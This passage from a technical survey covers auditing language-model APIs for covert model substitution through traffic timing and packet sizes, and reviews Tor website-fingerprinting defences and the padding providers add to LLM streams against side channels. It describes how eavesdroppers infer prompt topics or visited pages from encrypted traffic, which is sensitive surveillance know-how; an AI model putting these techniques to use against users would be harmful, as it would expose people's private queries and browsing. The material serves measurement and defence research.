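Methods that infer a model's architecture from timing also depend on the deployment. To estimate the number of layers, Ellis and colleagues measure how the response time grows with the length of the prompt and fit the formula

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

T is the response time, L is the number of layers, ℓ is the prompt length in tokens and d is the hidden size. α is a fixed overhead, and β covers hardware speed, numerical precision, software efficiency and some details of the model's design. Ellis and colleagues estimate β from open models and apply it to the unknown model.

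β and L appear only as a product, so an 80-layer model running on a server twice as fast as the one used for calibration will look like a 40-layer model. Even in the researchers' own tests, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β from the rest. The paper describes an extension for different hardware, but the researchers acknowledge that the method depends on a calibrated server and that they haven't tested it in varied serving environments.

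Majidi and colleagues include hardware parameters in their timing model, which may reduce this problem, but a different architecture on a different deployment might still produce the same timings.

Providers could make these calculations more useful by committing to a particular deployment. Artificial Analysis already requires the hosts it lists to confirm, on request, which model version, precision and context length they use for its tests. To calculate a speed limit, a customer would also need to know the hardware and the speculative decoding settings.

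## Base rates when the target is an API endpoint

Low base rates are a problem on Tor because people rarely visit the pages an observer is looking for. An auditor of language model APIs has a similar problem if few providers secretly substitute another model. But the auditor can combine evidence from many requests to decide whether a provider does this, whereas the Tor observer has to identify the page anew for each page load.

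Tor's single ratio of unmonitored to monitored visits therefore becomes three quantities:

- the share of endpoints that substitute the model at all
- ε, the share of requests that a cheating endpoint sends to the substitute
- the number of endpoints and time windows that the auditor checks

### How many endpoints cheat

Suppose that a test catches 90% of the endpoints that substitute and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If 1% of endpoints cheat, then 1,000 endpoints include 10 cheats and 990 honest ones. The test catches 9 of the cheats and flags about 50 honest endpoints, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, where b is the base rate:

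precision = recall × b / (recall × b + FPR × (1 − b))

With b = 0.458, the probability that an alarm is correct is 0.412 / (0.412 + 0.027), or about 94%, whereas in the other market an alarm from the same test is probably wrong.

The 45.8% is the failure rate that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found at three resellers, and it applies only to a market as suspect as that one. Even there, the rate ranged from two of eight endpoints at one reseller to five of eight at another. Counting only the six failures that look like downgrades gives a base rate of 25% and a precision of 86%.

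Nobody has measured the base rate of cheating on developers' own APIs, so the 1% is only an illustration. An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.90/0.05 = 18, so cheating is the more likely explanation only if the base rate is above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

### How many requests go to the substitute

A test's recall depends on ε and on how many requests the auditor sends. Suppose that 5% of honest responses and 90% of substituted ones look odd in some way, such as their timing or packet sizes. An honest endpoint then produces odd responses at a rate of p₀ = 0.05, and a cheating one at

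p₁ = (1 − ε) × 0.05 + ε × 0.90

which is 13.5% for ε = 10% and 5.85% for ε = 1%. The auditor counts the odd responses and raises an alarm if there are too many. For a 5% false-alarm level and 90% power (the chance of catching a real substitution), the normal approximation gives the number of independent requests needed:

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that cut off 5% and 10% of a normal distribution.

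| | ε = 10% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests needed, normal approximation | 88 | 6,016 |
| Requests needed, exact binomial | 94 | about 6,070 |

The exact figures are slightly higher because the threshold must be a whole number. With 90 requests, an alarm at eight odd responses would go off for 8% of honest endpoints, so the threshold has to be nine. That lowers the false-alarm rate to 3.6% but also lowers the power to 87%. For ε = 1%, 6,000 requests give a power of about 89%.

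Reducing ε by a factor of ten means the audit needs almost seventy times as many requests. The excess of odd responses shrinks in proportion to ε, but the random variation hardly changes, so the number of requests grows roughly as 1/ε². That number also depends on how different the substitute looks. If only 30% of its responses looked odd, detecting ε = 10% would take about 780 requests.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove that the number of requests needed grows only as 1/ε if honest responses almost never show the oddity. A single odd response is then enough to raise an alarm. If 90% of substituted responses were odd, 26 requests would detect substitution at ε = 10% with 90% power, and 256 would detect it at ε = 1%. But to keep the false-alarm level at 5% over 256 requests, fewer than about 1 in 5,000 honest responses can be odd. Confirming that would take about 15,000 honest responses with no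 odd ones.

A small ε can result from a bug as well as from cheating. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug introduced in August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs. If those responses had looked odd as often as the substituted ones in the example, an auditor would have needed about 9,300 requests to notice, and would then have wrongly suspected a substitution. A later load-balancing change increased the share of affected requests. Many more users then had problems while others saw none, so two auditors could have measured different values of ε in the same week.

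All these counts assume that the provider routes each request independently. A gateway might keep a customer on the same model for a whole session. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated this with 80 requests and ε = 30%. Their test caught every substitution when the requests were independent, 97% when the gateway switched in blocks of about four, and 77% with blocks of about sixteen. Eighty requests in blocks of sixteen amount to only about five independent observations. An auditor can reduce the problem by spreading requests over many sessions and days.

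### Why repetition helps an auditor

An auditor who worries about false alarms can send more requests and set a higher threshold. For example, the auditor could send 197 requests, roughly twice as many as before, and raise an alarm at 21 or more odd responses. An honest endpoint would reach that threshold only about 0.1% of the time, while an endpoint with ε = 10% would reach it about 90% of the time. If 1% of endpoints cheat in this way, about 90% of alarms would be correct, compared with 15% in the first example.

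Someone watching a single Tor visit has only one trace. People often return to the same pages, as Wang points out, but the user decides when. An API auditor can collect more traces the same day by sending another hundred requests.

### How many endpoints and hours the auditor watches

The more often a monitor checks an endpoint, the more false alarms it will raise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints for more than four months, using the probabilities that the APIs report for a single token. That is at least 540,000 checks. At a 5% false-positive rate per check, they would produce about 27,000 false alarms even if no endpoint ever changed.

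The study avoided this by flagging a change only when the test statistic was high both in absolute terms and compared with the endpoint's own past variation. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The researchers had no record of what had changed, so the share of correct alarms is unknown.

Checking one endpoint repeatedly causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests methods for detecting changes in systems that evaluate language models. One common method compares recent results with a baseline at the 5% level and repeats the test after every observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in the other. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the test is repeated.

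A sequential test can correct for this. The version in *Who Drifted* keeps a running score of the evidence that an endpoint has changed. If it hasn't, the chance that the score ever passes 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks. This limit applies to each endpoint separately, so an auditor watching 189 unchanged endpoints could still expect up to about nine false alarms.

### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

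Sending more requests reduces only the errors that are independent between requests. If the hardware changes and an auditor still uses the old baseline, they will make the same mistake each time.

Suppose an honest provider moves to faster hardware, and 20% of its responses now look odd instead of 5%. The auditor keeps the old threshold and still assumes 90% of substituted responses look odd. The auditor would then estimate ε, the fraction of responses that were substituted, as (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 18%, although the true value is zero.

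| Requests | Chance of an alarm on the old hardware | Chance of an alarm on the new hardware | Apparent ε, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6% | 59% | 18% ± 21 points |
| 50 | 3.8% | 95% | 18% ± 13 points |
| 94 | 4.6% | 99.8% | 18% ± 10 points |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | practically 100% | 18% ± 0.9 points |

If the provider diverts no requests, the auditor might still doubt a finding of diversion after 20 requests, but after 10,000 would report that the provider diverts between 17% and 19% of them.

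A baseline taken from too few honest responses can cause a similar error. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's audit had a low average false-positive rate across 218 pairs of an advertised model and a possible substitute, but the rate for one pair was 55.7%. The worst cases came from 22 pairs for which the honest sample happened to contain no odd responses, so the audit compared later responses with a baseline of zero. Sending more requests to the suspected endpoint wouldn't have corrected that baseline.

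Changes at endpoints are also fairly common. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports daily tests of 53 endpoints over 23 days, using prompts that an endpoint answers sometimes one way and sometimes another, so that even a slight change shifts how often it gives each answer. Eight endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days. The study doesn't establish why, and a traffic monitor would respond to different changes. But if 1% of endpoints were cheating and an audit caught them all, while 15% of honest endpoints changed during the audit and set off alarms, only about 6% of the alarms would be correct, however many requests the audit sent.

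### Telling a new server from a new model

An auditor can remove some shared errors by testing a reference endpoint at the same time as the target, because a model's accuracy can vary between dates. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) compares models' accuracy at low and high reasoning effort on four dates about two weeks apart, with the same questions and settings. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort ranged from 71% to 87%. A customer who had saved the best result as a reference and tested a reseller on the worst day would have seen a drop of 16 percentage points even if the reseller had not cheated.

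If the auditor alternates requests between a reseller and the developer's own API, a change at the developer should affect both and mostly cancel out. The comparison takes more requests because both measurements contain random error. In the earlier example with ε = 10%, the auditor would need about 200 requests to each endpoint, instead of about 90 requests to a single endpoint.

Testing the suspected API and a reference API at the same time works best for resellers of a proprietary model, whose requests should all end up on the developer's servers. It is less useful for open models, because each host has its own hardware. If the suspected host installs new chips and the reference host doesn't, testing them together won't prevent a false alarm.

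Another approach is to run a text-based test when the traffic changes. In the first example, an alarm meant a 15% chance of cheating. Suppose the text-based test is as accurate as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' fingerprint, with 3% false positives and 5% misses. If an endpoint failed that test too, the chance of cheating would rise to about 85%. If it passed, the chance would fall to about 1%.

These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. That is plausible when server load changes, but less so for a quantised copy, which can change both speed and wording. The fingerprint's error rates also come from endpoints that replaced the model on every request. If ε is small, the text-based test needs many requests as well, and it must run before the provider switches back.

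The third option is to set the threshold using many honest deployments instead of one. *API-TAIL* does this for text, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, their audit flagged the model developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time.

When estimating how often honest endpoints exceed a limit, the sample size is the number of endpoints, not the number of responses. *API-TAIL*'s main data set has almost 144,000 responses but only 26 ordinary honest endpoints. All 26 stayed below the researchers' 10% limit, but even if they were a random sample, up to 11% of all such endpoints could still exceed it, at 95% confidence.

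A traffic threshold loose enough to accept every honest host may accept almost anything. Hosts of the same open model can differ in speed more than fiftyfold, so an auditor who accepts them all would learn very little from speed. Packet sizes might vary less once the auditor removes the wrapper around the text, but no published study has measured them across many hosts of the same model.

### Substitutes missing from the training set

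A provider may substitute a model that the auditor has never recorded. If the auditor mistakes it for the advertised model, the audit misses the fraud. On Tor, where unfamiliar traffic is usually innocent, mistaking it for a monitored page causes a false alarm instead.

To avoid this, an auditor can check whether a response looks like the advertised model's, rather than which known model it most resembles. Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested this on text by removing each substitute from their library before the audit. With ε = 30%, their test still caught 78% of substitutions on average, compared with 85% when the library included the substitute. It relied only on what the advertised model's responses normally look like.

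Without examples from the substitute, the auditor can't estimate ε properly, because the share of substituted responses that look odd is unknown. Assuming that all of them do gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ (f − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where f is the share of odd responses observed. If the true ε is 10% and 90% of substituted responses look odd, f is 13.5% and the bound is 8.9%, which is close. If only 30% look odd, f is 7.5% and the bound is 2.6%, so the auditor would report about a quarter of the real substitution.

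Recognising that a response comes from an unknown model is harder. Zhang, Zhang and Qin set a threshold that accepted 95% of responses from known models and tested it on groups of eight responses. The threshold rejected 26% of the groups from unknown models when the pool contained 17 models, but only 11% when it contained 45. A larger pool makes an unknown model more likely to resemble a known one.

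Researchers could run a similar experiment on traffic using Pouryousef and colleagues' data. They could leave out one of the ten models and count how often the classifier mistakes its traces for those of a particular advertised model. But the data come from a single server, so they can't show how often the audit would flag an honest provider that runs the advertised model on different equipment.

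## Padding and batching defences for web traffic

A defence against website fingerprinting can change the size, timing, total number or path of packets. Tor already makes its cells equal in size, but pages still differ in their bursts, total data and loading time. Defences for Tor therefore send packets on a schedule, add dummy packets, or split a page load across several connections. Dummy packets carry no useful data, but encryption makes them look like any other packet.

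Dummy packets use bandwidth, and an overhead of 100% means sending twice as much data. Delaying real packets until a scheduled time, which is similar to batching, makes pages load more slowly.

### Sending at a constant rate

BuFLO, a design from 2012, sends packets of one size at fixed intervals. Each packet carries real data if any is waiting and dummy data otherwise. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2015) tested a version that sends a 1,500-byte packet every 20 milliseconds for at least ten seconds. That comes to at least 500 packets in each direction, so a page that needs 300 incoming packets looks the same as one that needs 450. But a page that needs 700 takes 14 seconds, and because BuFLO stops as soon as the page has finished, the duration reveals the page's size.

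Tamaraw fixes this by continuing to send packets until their number is a multiple of a number L. If L is 100, pages that need 2,310 and 2,390 incoming packets both end at 2,400. If their outgoing counts also round up to the same number, an observer can't tell the two pages apart. Tamaraw uses different rates for incoming and outgoing traffic because pages send far more data to the user than they receive. Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues call it an "existence proof" that a defence can be both efficient and secure in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014).

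Later measurements suggest that "efficient" was too generous a description. Sirinam, Imani and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Fingerprinting*, found that BuFLO added 246% to the data and 137% to the loading time, while Tamaraw added 328% and 242%. No classifier they tried identified more than 17% of visits among 95 sites under either defence, whereas the best classifier identified 98.3% of visits when no defence was used.

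Tamaraw's overhead depends heavily on its settings. Juarez and colleagues used a slow schedule, with one incoming packet every 138 milliseconds, and measured 38% more data and 200% more delay. Holland and Hopper (2020), in *RegulaTor*, sent one every 12 milliseconds and measured 196% more data and 37% more delay. They also counted the delay only up to the last real packet, leaving out the padding after it.

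### What a provable bound covers

With Tamaraw, an observer learns only the padded lengths. Suppose that 100 equally popular pages produce just ten different padded traces. For each trace, the observer can do no better than name one of the pages that produce it, so they can name at most ten of the 100 pages correctly. If each page always produces the same padded trace, then

accuracy ≤ number of different padded traces / number of pages

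This limit on the observer's accuracy holds for any classifier, including future ones. If some pages are more popular than others, the observer should guess the most popular page that could have produced each trace, and the limit becomes the sum of those pages' shares of all visits.

Making pages look alike requires a minimum amount of extra data, because a defence can add data but can't remove any. For pages of 1, 2 and 10 megabytes, it must send at least 10 megabytes each, or 30 in total instead of 13, an overhead of 131%. Padding only the smallest page, to 2 megabytes, adds 8% but leaves the largest page identifiable by its size. Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson (2014), in *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, derived lower bounds on the overhead that any defence needs for a given level of security.

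The limit on accuracy is an average over all pages, so an observer may identify visits to one particular page more accurately. *The One-Page Setting* argues that the usual tests, with many monitored pages, make the observer's task too hard, and reports that Tamaraw failed a stricter test based on a single page. The example above shows how this can happen. Suppose ten pages share each of the ten traces, and the observer raises an alarm whenever the padded length matches that of one target page. The observer catches every visit to the target and wrongly flags visits to nine of the other 99 pages, a false-positive rate of about 9%. If half of all visits were to the target, about 95% of the observer's decisions would be correct. With 1,000 other visits for each visit to the target, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct.

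A proof also covers only the features it takes into account. Walkie-Talkie (2017) pads pages in pairs so that both have the same sequence of packet directions, which limits a classifier that uses only directions to 50% accuracy. Deep Fingerprinting reached 49.7%. But Walkie-Talkie doesn't make the timing identical, and a later classifier that used timing exceeded 90% on simulated Walkie-Talkie traffic.

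### Filling the gaps with dummy packets

WTF-PAD, which Juarez and colleagues designed, never delays real packets. It adds dummies during unusually long pauses, so that the pauses reveal less about the page. The user's software and a relay each follow the same procedure:

1. When real data arrives, send it immediately and start a timer. Draw its length at random from a list based on typical pauses between bursts.
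2. If more real data arrives before the timer runs out, send it and start a new timer.
3. If the timer runs out, send a dummy and begin a fake burst, with short random delays between the dummies.
4. End the fake burst when a draw returns "infinity" instead of a delay. If real data arrives in the meantime, send it at once.

The number of "infinity" entries controls how long the fake bursts last. With K ordinary entries and k infinite ones, the average number of draws until the first infinite one is (K + k + 1)/(k + 1). For K = 300 and k = 32, that is about ten, so fake bursts average roughly nine or ten dummies.

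In the original tests, WTF-PAD reduced the accuracy of the best available classifier from 91% to 20% among 100 pages. It increased the data transferred by 54% and added no delay. This looked like a much better trade-off than Tamaraw's, but WTF-PAD does not guarantee a limit on the accuracy of other classifiers. It leaves real packets at their original times, so the traces of two pages may still differ in ways that the tested classifiers missed.

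Sirinam and colleagues showed in 2018 that some classifiers could still identify most visits protected by WTF-PAD. They recorded 1,000 loads of each of 95 sites, applied WTF-PAD to the traces and trained several classifiers on them. A nearest-neighbour classifier of the type used in the original tests identified 16% of visits, k-fingerprinting 69%, and Deep Fingerprinting 90.7%. They attribute Deep Fingerprinting's result to its convolutional network, which can recognise the patterns that WTF-PAD leaves intact wherever they occur in a trace. More training data probably helped too. The original tests used only 40 loads per page, and k-fingerprinting had reached only 30% in an earlier test of a similar defence.

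### Random dummies and standard surges

FRONT (2020) also adds dummies without delaying anything, but concentrates them near the start of the page load, where classifiers had found the most useful information. For each load, the user's software and the relay choose at random how many dummies to send and how to spread them out. The times follow a Rayleigh distribution, with density

f(t) = (t/w²) × exp(−t²/2w²)

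where t is the time since the start and w is a random value, between 1 and 14 seconds in the settings that Holland and Hopper tested. The dummies come most densely at time w. If w is 5 seconds, half of them are due within 5.9 seconds and 86% within ten. Because w and the number of dummies change each time, two loads of the same page can look quite different.

RegulaTor, which Holland and Hopper designed, instead makes different pages look more alike. They noticed that most page loads begin with a surge of incoming packets that then dies away. A constant rate fits that shape badly, since it delays packets during the surge and wastes dummies afterwards. RegulaTor therefore sends incoming packets at a falling rate:

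rate = R × Dᵗ

where t is the number of seconds since the surge began. In the stronger of two versions, R is 277 packets per second and D is 0.94, so the rate falls to about 149 after ten seconds. If too many real packets are waiting (about 530 at that point), RegulaTor starts a new surge. It sends dummies when no real data is available, up to a random limit. Outgoing packets follow at about a quarter of the incoming rate, but any that has waited 1.77 seconds goes out immediately.

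Holland and Hopper compared the defences using recordings of 95 sites made by Sirinam and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of the best of three classifiers, each retrained on the defended traffic.

| Defence | Best accuracy | Extra data | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | – | – |
| WTF-PAD | 94.2% | 54% | 0% |
| FRONT, up to 1,700 dummies each way | 78.2% | 81% | 0% |
| FRONT, up to 2,500 dummies each way | 69.8% | 119% | 0% |
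| RegulaTor, light version | 34.8% | 48% | 8.9% |
| RegulaTor, heavy version | 25.4% | 80% | 6.6% |
| Tamaraw | 17.0% | 196% | 36.9% |

RegulaTor offers most of Tamaraw's protection with well under half the extra data, at least against these classifiers. This comparison may overstate its protection, because Holland and Hopper tuned its settings against one of the three classifiers on the same recordings. But RegulaTor still worked on live Tor traffic, where, with the rate adjusted for larger pages, that classifier identified 11.6% of visits and pages took 13.9% longer to load. RegulaTor has no guarantee like Tamaraw's, because the page's traffic still affects when new surges start and when the dummy packets run out, so a future classifier could do much better against it.

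### Testing defences against a prepared observer

Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, retested nine defences, assuming that the observer can adapt to each one. Anyone can run a public defence on their own traffic and train a classifier on the result, which several of the original evaluations hadn't allowed for.

DFD lengthens each burst by a random percentage. Its designers reported accuracy below 15%, but they had trained their classifiers on bursts lengthened by a fixed percentage and tested them on random ones. When Mathews and colleagues used random percentages for both, accuracy rose to 94.2%, almost as high as with no defence. Attacking FRONT took more work. Mathews and colleagues trained the classifier on many randomly padded copies of each trace, starting with a few sites and gradually adding more, so that it learned to ignore the dummy packets.

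These are their results for seven of the nine defences. The recordings cover 95 sites with ten pages each, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable with those in the previous table.

| Defence | Method | Best accuracy | Extra data | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.1% | – | – |
| DFD | Longer bursts | 94.2% | 54% | 0% |
| BANP | Dummies and delays designed to fool classifiers | 89.6% | 20% | 411% |
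| FRONT | Random dummies near the start | 81.8% | 48% | 0% |
| Interspace | Adaptive dummies, like WTF-PAD | 76.1% | 98% | 0% |
| HyWF | Two internet connections | 56.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DynaFlow | Fixed rates that change now and then | 38.3% | 141% | 6% |
| TrafficSliver | Five Tor circuits | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |

The extra data is totalled across all page loads, so large pages dominate the figure. FRONT added 48% by that measure, but its average overhead per page was 339%, because a thousand dummy packets add proportionally far more to a small page than to a large one.

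Mathews and colleagues still argue for deploying an imperfect defence, because even a modest loss of accuracy can produce many more false alarms. Sirinam and colleagues' open-world results support this. WTF-PAD lowered Deep Fingerprinting's precision from 0.99 to 0.96 and its recall from 0.94 to 0.68. The test contained 9,500 monitored visits and 20,000 others, which implies that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.45% to about 1.35%. If there were 1,000 other visits for each monitored one, WTF-PAD would lower precision from about 17% to about 5%. These figures are rough because the published precisions are rounded, but they suggest that even a defence that fails in a closed world can make an observer's alarms much less reliable when the target is rare.

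### Splitting traffic across several paths

TrafficSliver has the best result in the table and adds no dummy packets. It splits the traffic into batches of random size and sends them through up to five guards, so each guard sees only some of the packets. A middle relay then recombines the batches.

The 5.4% may overstate the protection. Mathews and colleagues used live traffic for TrafficSliver, so they couldn't generate extra copies of each trace for training. Accuracy reached 41% in a simulation that used different recordings and allowed extra copies. The zeros in the table also exclude the time and work of building the extra circuits. Above all, splitting traffic between guards doesn't protect against the user's internet provider, which sees all the paths.

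Conflux, Tor's own traffic-splitting system, wasn't designed to prevent fingerprinting. It uses two circuits with different guards, and by default it sends data over the one with the shorter round trip if that circuit has room. The guard that responds faster should therefore see more of the page. The preferred circuit can change several times during one page load.

In a study published in March 2026, Shadbeh and colleagues measured this advantage by adding delay to traffic between their Canadian computer and every guard except their own. With no added delay, their guard carried a median of 42% of each page load. When the other guards' round trips were 128 milliseconds longer, it carried 76%. The table shows how this changed the recall of two classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.5%.

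| Classifier | Recall with no added delay | Recall with a 128 ms advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.522 | 0.881 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.189 | 0.736 |

Almost all the improvement came from page loads in which the guard saw the beginning. When the guard missed the beginning, Deep Fingerprinting's recall was only 0.018 without the advantage and 0.053 with it. An attacker can't choose how far away its users are, but a guard close to some of them would have this advantage without doing anything unusual.

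Even with the faster guard, an attack would have trouble identifying visits to rare pages. If there are 1,000 other visits for each visit to a monitored page, a 0.5% false-positive rate produces five false alarms per monitored visit. Robust Fingerprinting's precision would then be about 9% without the faster guard's advantage and 15% with it, ignoring cases where it confuses one monitored page with another.

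Splitting and padding can also work together. Mathews and colleagues simulated a two-way version of TrafficSliver combined with FRONT. The highest attack accuracy was 29.4% when FRONT padded each path separately and 50.5% when it padded the traffic before the split, so most of the benefit depended on the order.

### Padding in Tor and Mullvad

Tor's circuit padding framework adds dummy traffic to its circuits. According to the Tor Project's *Sponsor2 2019 outcomes*, the developers used it to deploy defences on the live network without delaying real content. Those defences disguise the setup of connections to onion services, not the loading of ordinary pages. In Shadbeh and colleagues' main experiment, before Conflux, Deep Fingerprinting caught 92% of monitored visits despite Tor's default padding.

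The framework also limits which defences Tor could adopt next. Mathews and colleagues point out that it can't delay real cells, which rules out BuFLO, Tamaraw and RegulaTor. FRONT doesn't fit easily because its padding depends on the time since the page load began. Interspace would work in the framework as it is, but it roughly doubles the traffic and still leaves the attack's accuracy at 76%.

Defences that delay packets can run as a pluggable transport, an add-on that disguises the traffic between a user and a bridge (a relay through which some users enter Tor). Holland and Hopper tested RegulaTor this way. But users have to set up a pluggable transport themselves, so most would remain unprotected.

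Mullvad, a Swedish virtual private network (VPN) provider, introduced a defence called DAITA (Defence against AI-guided Traffic Analysis) in 2024. Ordinary VPN packets vary in size, unlike Tor cells, so DAITA makes them all the same size. It then adds dummy packets in both directions between the customer's device and Mullvad's server. Customers choose whether to turn it on.

All these defences require both ends of the protected connection to cooperate and accept any extra data or delay. A user's computer controls only the packets it sends, while most of a web page travels the other way. A relay or VPN server therefore has to add the incoming dummies, hold packets back or divide the traffic between paths. Juarez and colleagues assume that this relay is trustworthy, because it can tell the dummies from the real packets and could ignore the dummies. Padding as far as Tor's middle relay protects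 against a malicious guard, but the middle relay must still cooperate.

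## What padding and batching do to the identification of models

Defences for Tor hide which page someone is loading. Language model providers pad and batch their streams mostly to hide what people ask about or to send fewer messages. As a side effect, this may make it harder to tell which model is answering.

### Why providers pad

In 2024 Weiss and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could turn token lengths back into text. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities. For example, at least 795,600 sentences fit "She has a ___ and a ___" if the observer knows only that the blanks are nouns of four and five letters. To narrow the choice, the researchers trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into sentences. They trained it on the target assistant's own answers, which use many stock phrases. A second model then guessed each later sentence, using the previous guess as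 context.

The method recovered the topic of an answer's opening sentence 53% of the time and came very close to the sentence's original meaning 27% of the time. It worked less well when the server grouped tokens. On OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs at the time, it succeeded on 17.7% of opening sentences, compared with 38% on the company's chat website without grouping.

Weiss and colleagues suggested adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the whole answer at once. Most of the companies they contacted fixed the problem within a month. Cloudflare added padding of random length to its own model service and to its AI Gateway, which customers can put in front of models running elsewhere.

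In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or tried the easier task of recognising a single topic. For each of 28 models, they trained classifiers to distinguish 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. They report average precision, for which 100% is perfect and random guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the models. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Classifiers that used only timing averaged about 70%.

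### What providers send now

By default, OpenAI pads each streamed piece of text with a field of random characters called "obfuscation". According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, turning it off saves bandwidth and is meant for customers who trust their network. OpenAI also offers this option in its Chat Completions interface.

The company says the padding is meant to make message sizes more uniform, whereas McDonald and Bar Or describe it as text of random length. Equal sizes would hide token lengths completely, while random padding only makes them harder to infer.

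Microsoft reported in November 2025 that its Azure service had copied OpenAI's field and that Mistral had added a similar one called "p". It also listed xAI among the companies with protections but didn't describe xAI's. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied to the researchers. Yandex's *Create a request* includes OpenAI's obfuscation option in an example, but this doesn't show that Yandex's servers send padding.

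Batching is more common than padding. *NetEcho* reports that the APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini put about two tokens in each packet, while the companies' chat websites combine batching with padding and send packets of several thousand bytes. It also states that only Cloudflare was known to pad API traffic. That was out of date when the paper appeared in October 2025, because OpenAI had started padding its API traffic in August.

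Padding protects only the connection it is applied to, not the separate stream that a reseller or app sends to its customers. *NetEcho* describes popular chatbot software that passes tokens on one at a time without padding, even when the API behind it pads or batches them. So someone watching the traffic between a reseller and its customers may see token lengths that the original provider had hidden.

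### How well the defences hide the prompt

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their topic classifier. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because the defences worked less well on it than on most other models.

| Defence | Who served the model | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
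| Injected dummy packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |

Only the padding result comes from traffic that a provider had defended. The researchers simulated batching on recorded traces by summing the sizes and times of every five packets. They also simulated the dummy packets, which made the traffic two to three times as large.

The effect of padding is hard to judge from one comparison. In the main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on unpadded traffic from Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, so the scores for two unpadded recordings differed by more than the padded and unpadded scores did. How the researchers balanced the two classes may explain some of this difference.

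A score above 90% can still be of little use for surveillance. The best score for that service in the main experiment was 93.4%. The researchers projected that if one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, an observer who wanted to catch 10% of those conversations would have a precision of 2.3%, or more than forty false alarms for each correct detection. They consider the risk that remains after padding too small to matter in practice with current methods.

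In the simulations, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models. The results were less consistent for services that already batched their tokens. The classifier scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and still scored 83.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

*NetEcho* shows that the effect of padding also depends on how the model generates text. Its classifier chose among ten medical or ten legal topics. Padding hid the lengths of the tokens but not how many arrived together. For GPT-4o, the number of tokens in each group didn't help the classifier, and its accuracy was 10–11%, about the same as guessing. For DeepSeek's API, accuracy was 73% on the medical topics and 54% on the legal ones. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, and the number it gets right depends on the text.

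The researchers also simulated dummy packets by copying real ones to random places in the stream. Adding up to 20% more packets reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. Doubling the number of packets reduced accuracy for the legal topics on DeepSeek's API from 94% to 12%. A classifier trained on traffic with that many dummy packets might do better, as happened with several of the Tor defences.

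In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, an observer tries to identify which of 50 medical questions someone asked from the number of tokens that speculative decoding produces at each step. The researchers padded the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes, which reduced accuracy to 2%, the same as guessing, but made the text 230 times as large. The average packet therefore held about 4.5 bytes of text before padding. The 230-fold increase excludes the wrapper around the text. If the wrapper were 300 bytes, the whole message would grow from about 304 to 1,324 bytes, a little over four times its original size.

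Random padding of up to 48 bytes added much less data and worked almost as well on two of the three systems tested. Accuracy fell to nearly 2% on those two, but on the third, REST, it fell only from 100% to 27%. REST drafts tokens by looking up similar passages in a store of earlier conversations, which makes its pattern unusually stable. Combining the tokens from 20 steps was less effective, leaving accuracy at 52% for REST and about 10% for the other two.

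All of these tests tried to identify the prompt, not the model. Each classifier compared traffic from a single model answering different questions, so the model's usual speed couldn't help tell them apart. This matters most for the timing results. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* reports that, with a server more than 1,500 miles away, packet sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time and timing only 14.4%. A simulated heavy load reduced the timing figure to 6.4%. Two models may also differ in average speed, which is much easier to measure through network noise than small timing variations within an answer.

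### The missing test on model identity

No published study appears to have tested how well a classifier identifies models from padded or deliberately batched traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues leave both defences to future work.

Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) tested another kind of defence in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*. They had a second language model rewrite each answer while keeping its meaning, which made the original model harder to identify from the text. They didn't study traffic, but rewriting, unlike padding, would interfere with the customer's evidence as well as the observer's.

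Alhazbi and colleagues' recordings in Sweden may also have been an accidental test of batching. If the long gaps in them came from packets that held many tokens, batches much larger than five tokens don't prevent identification, because the classifier still recognised most of the small models.

When Pouryousef and colleagues removed the 21 packet-size features from their classifier, it still identified the model 95.8% of the time. They infer that a defence which hides only packet size would leave the strongest evidence in place. But removing those features did not test padding, because the classifier still had the burst features, which include the number of bytes in each burst. That number is the sum of the packet sizes in the burst, so padding the packets would change it too.

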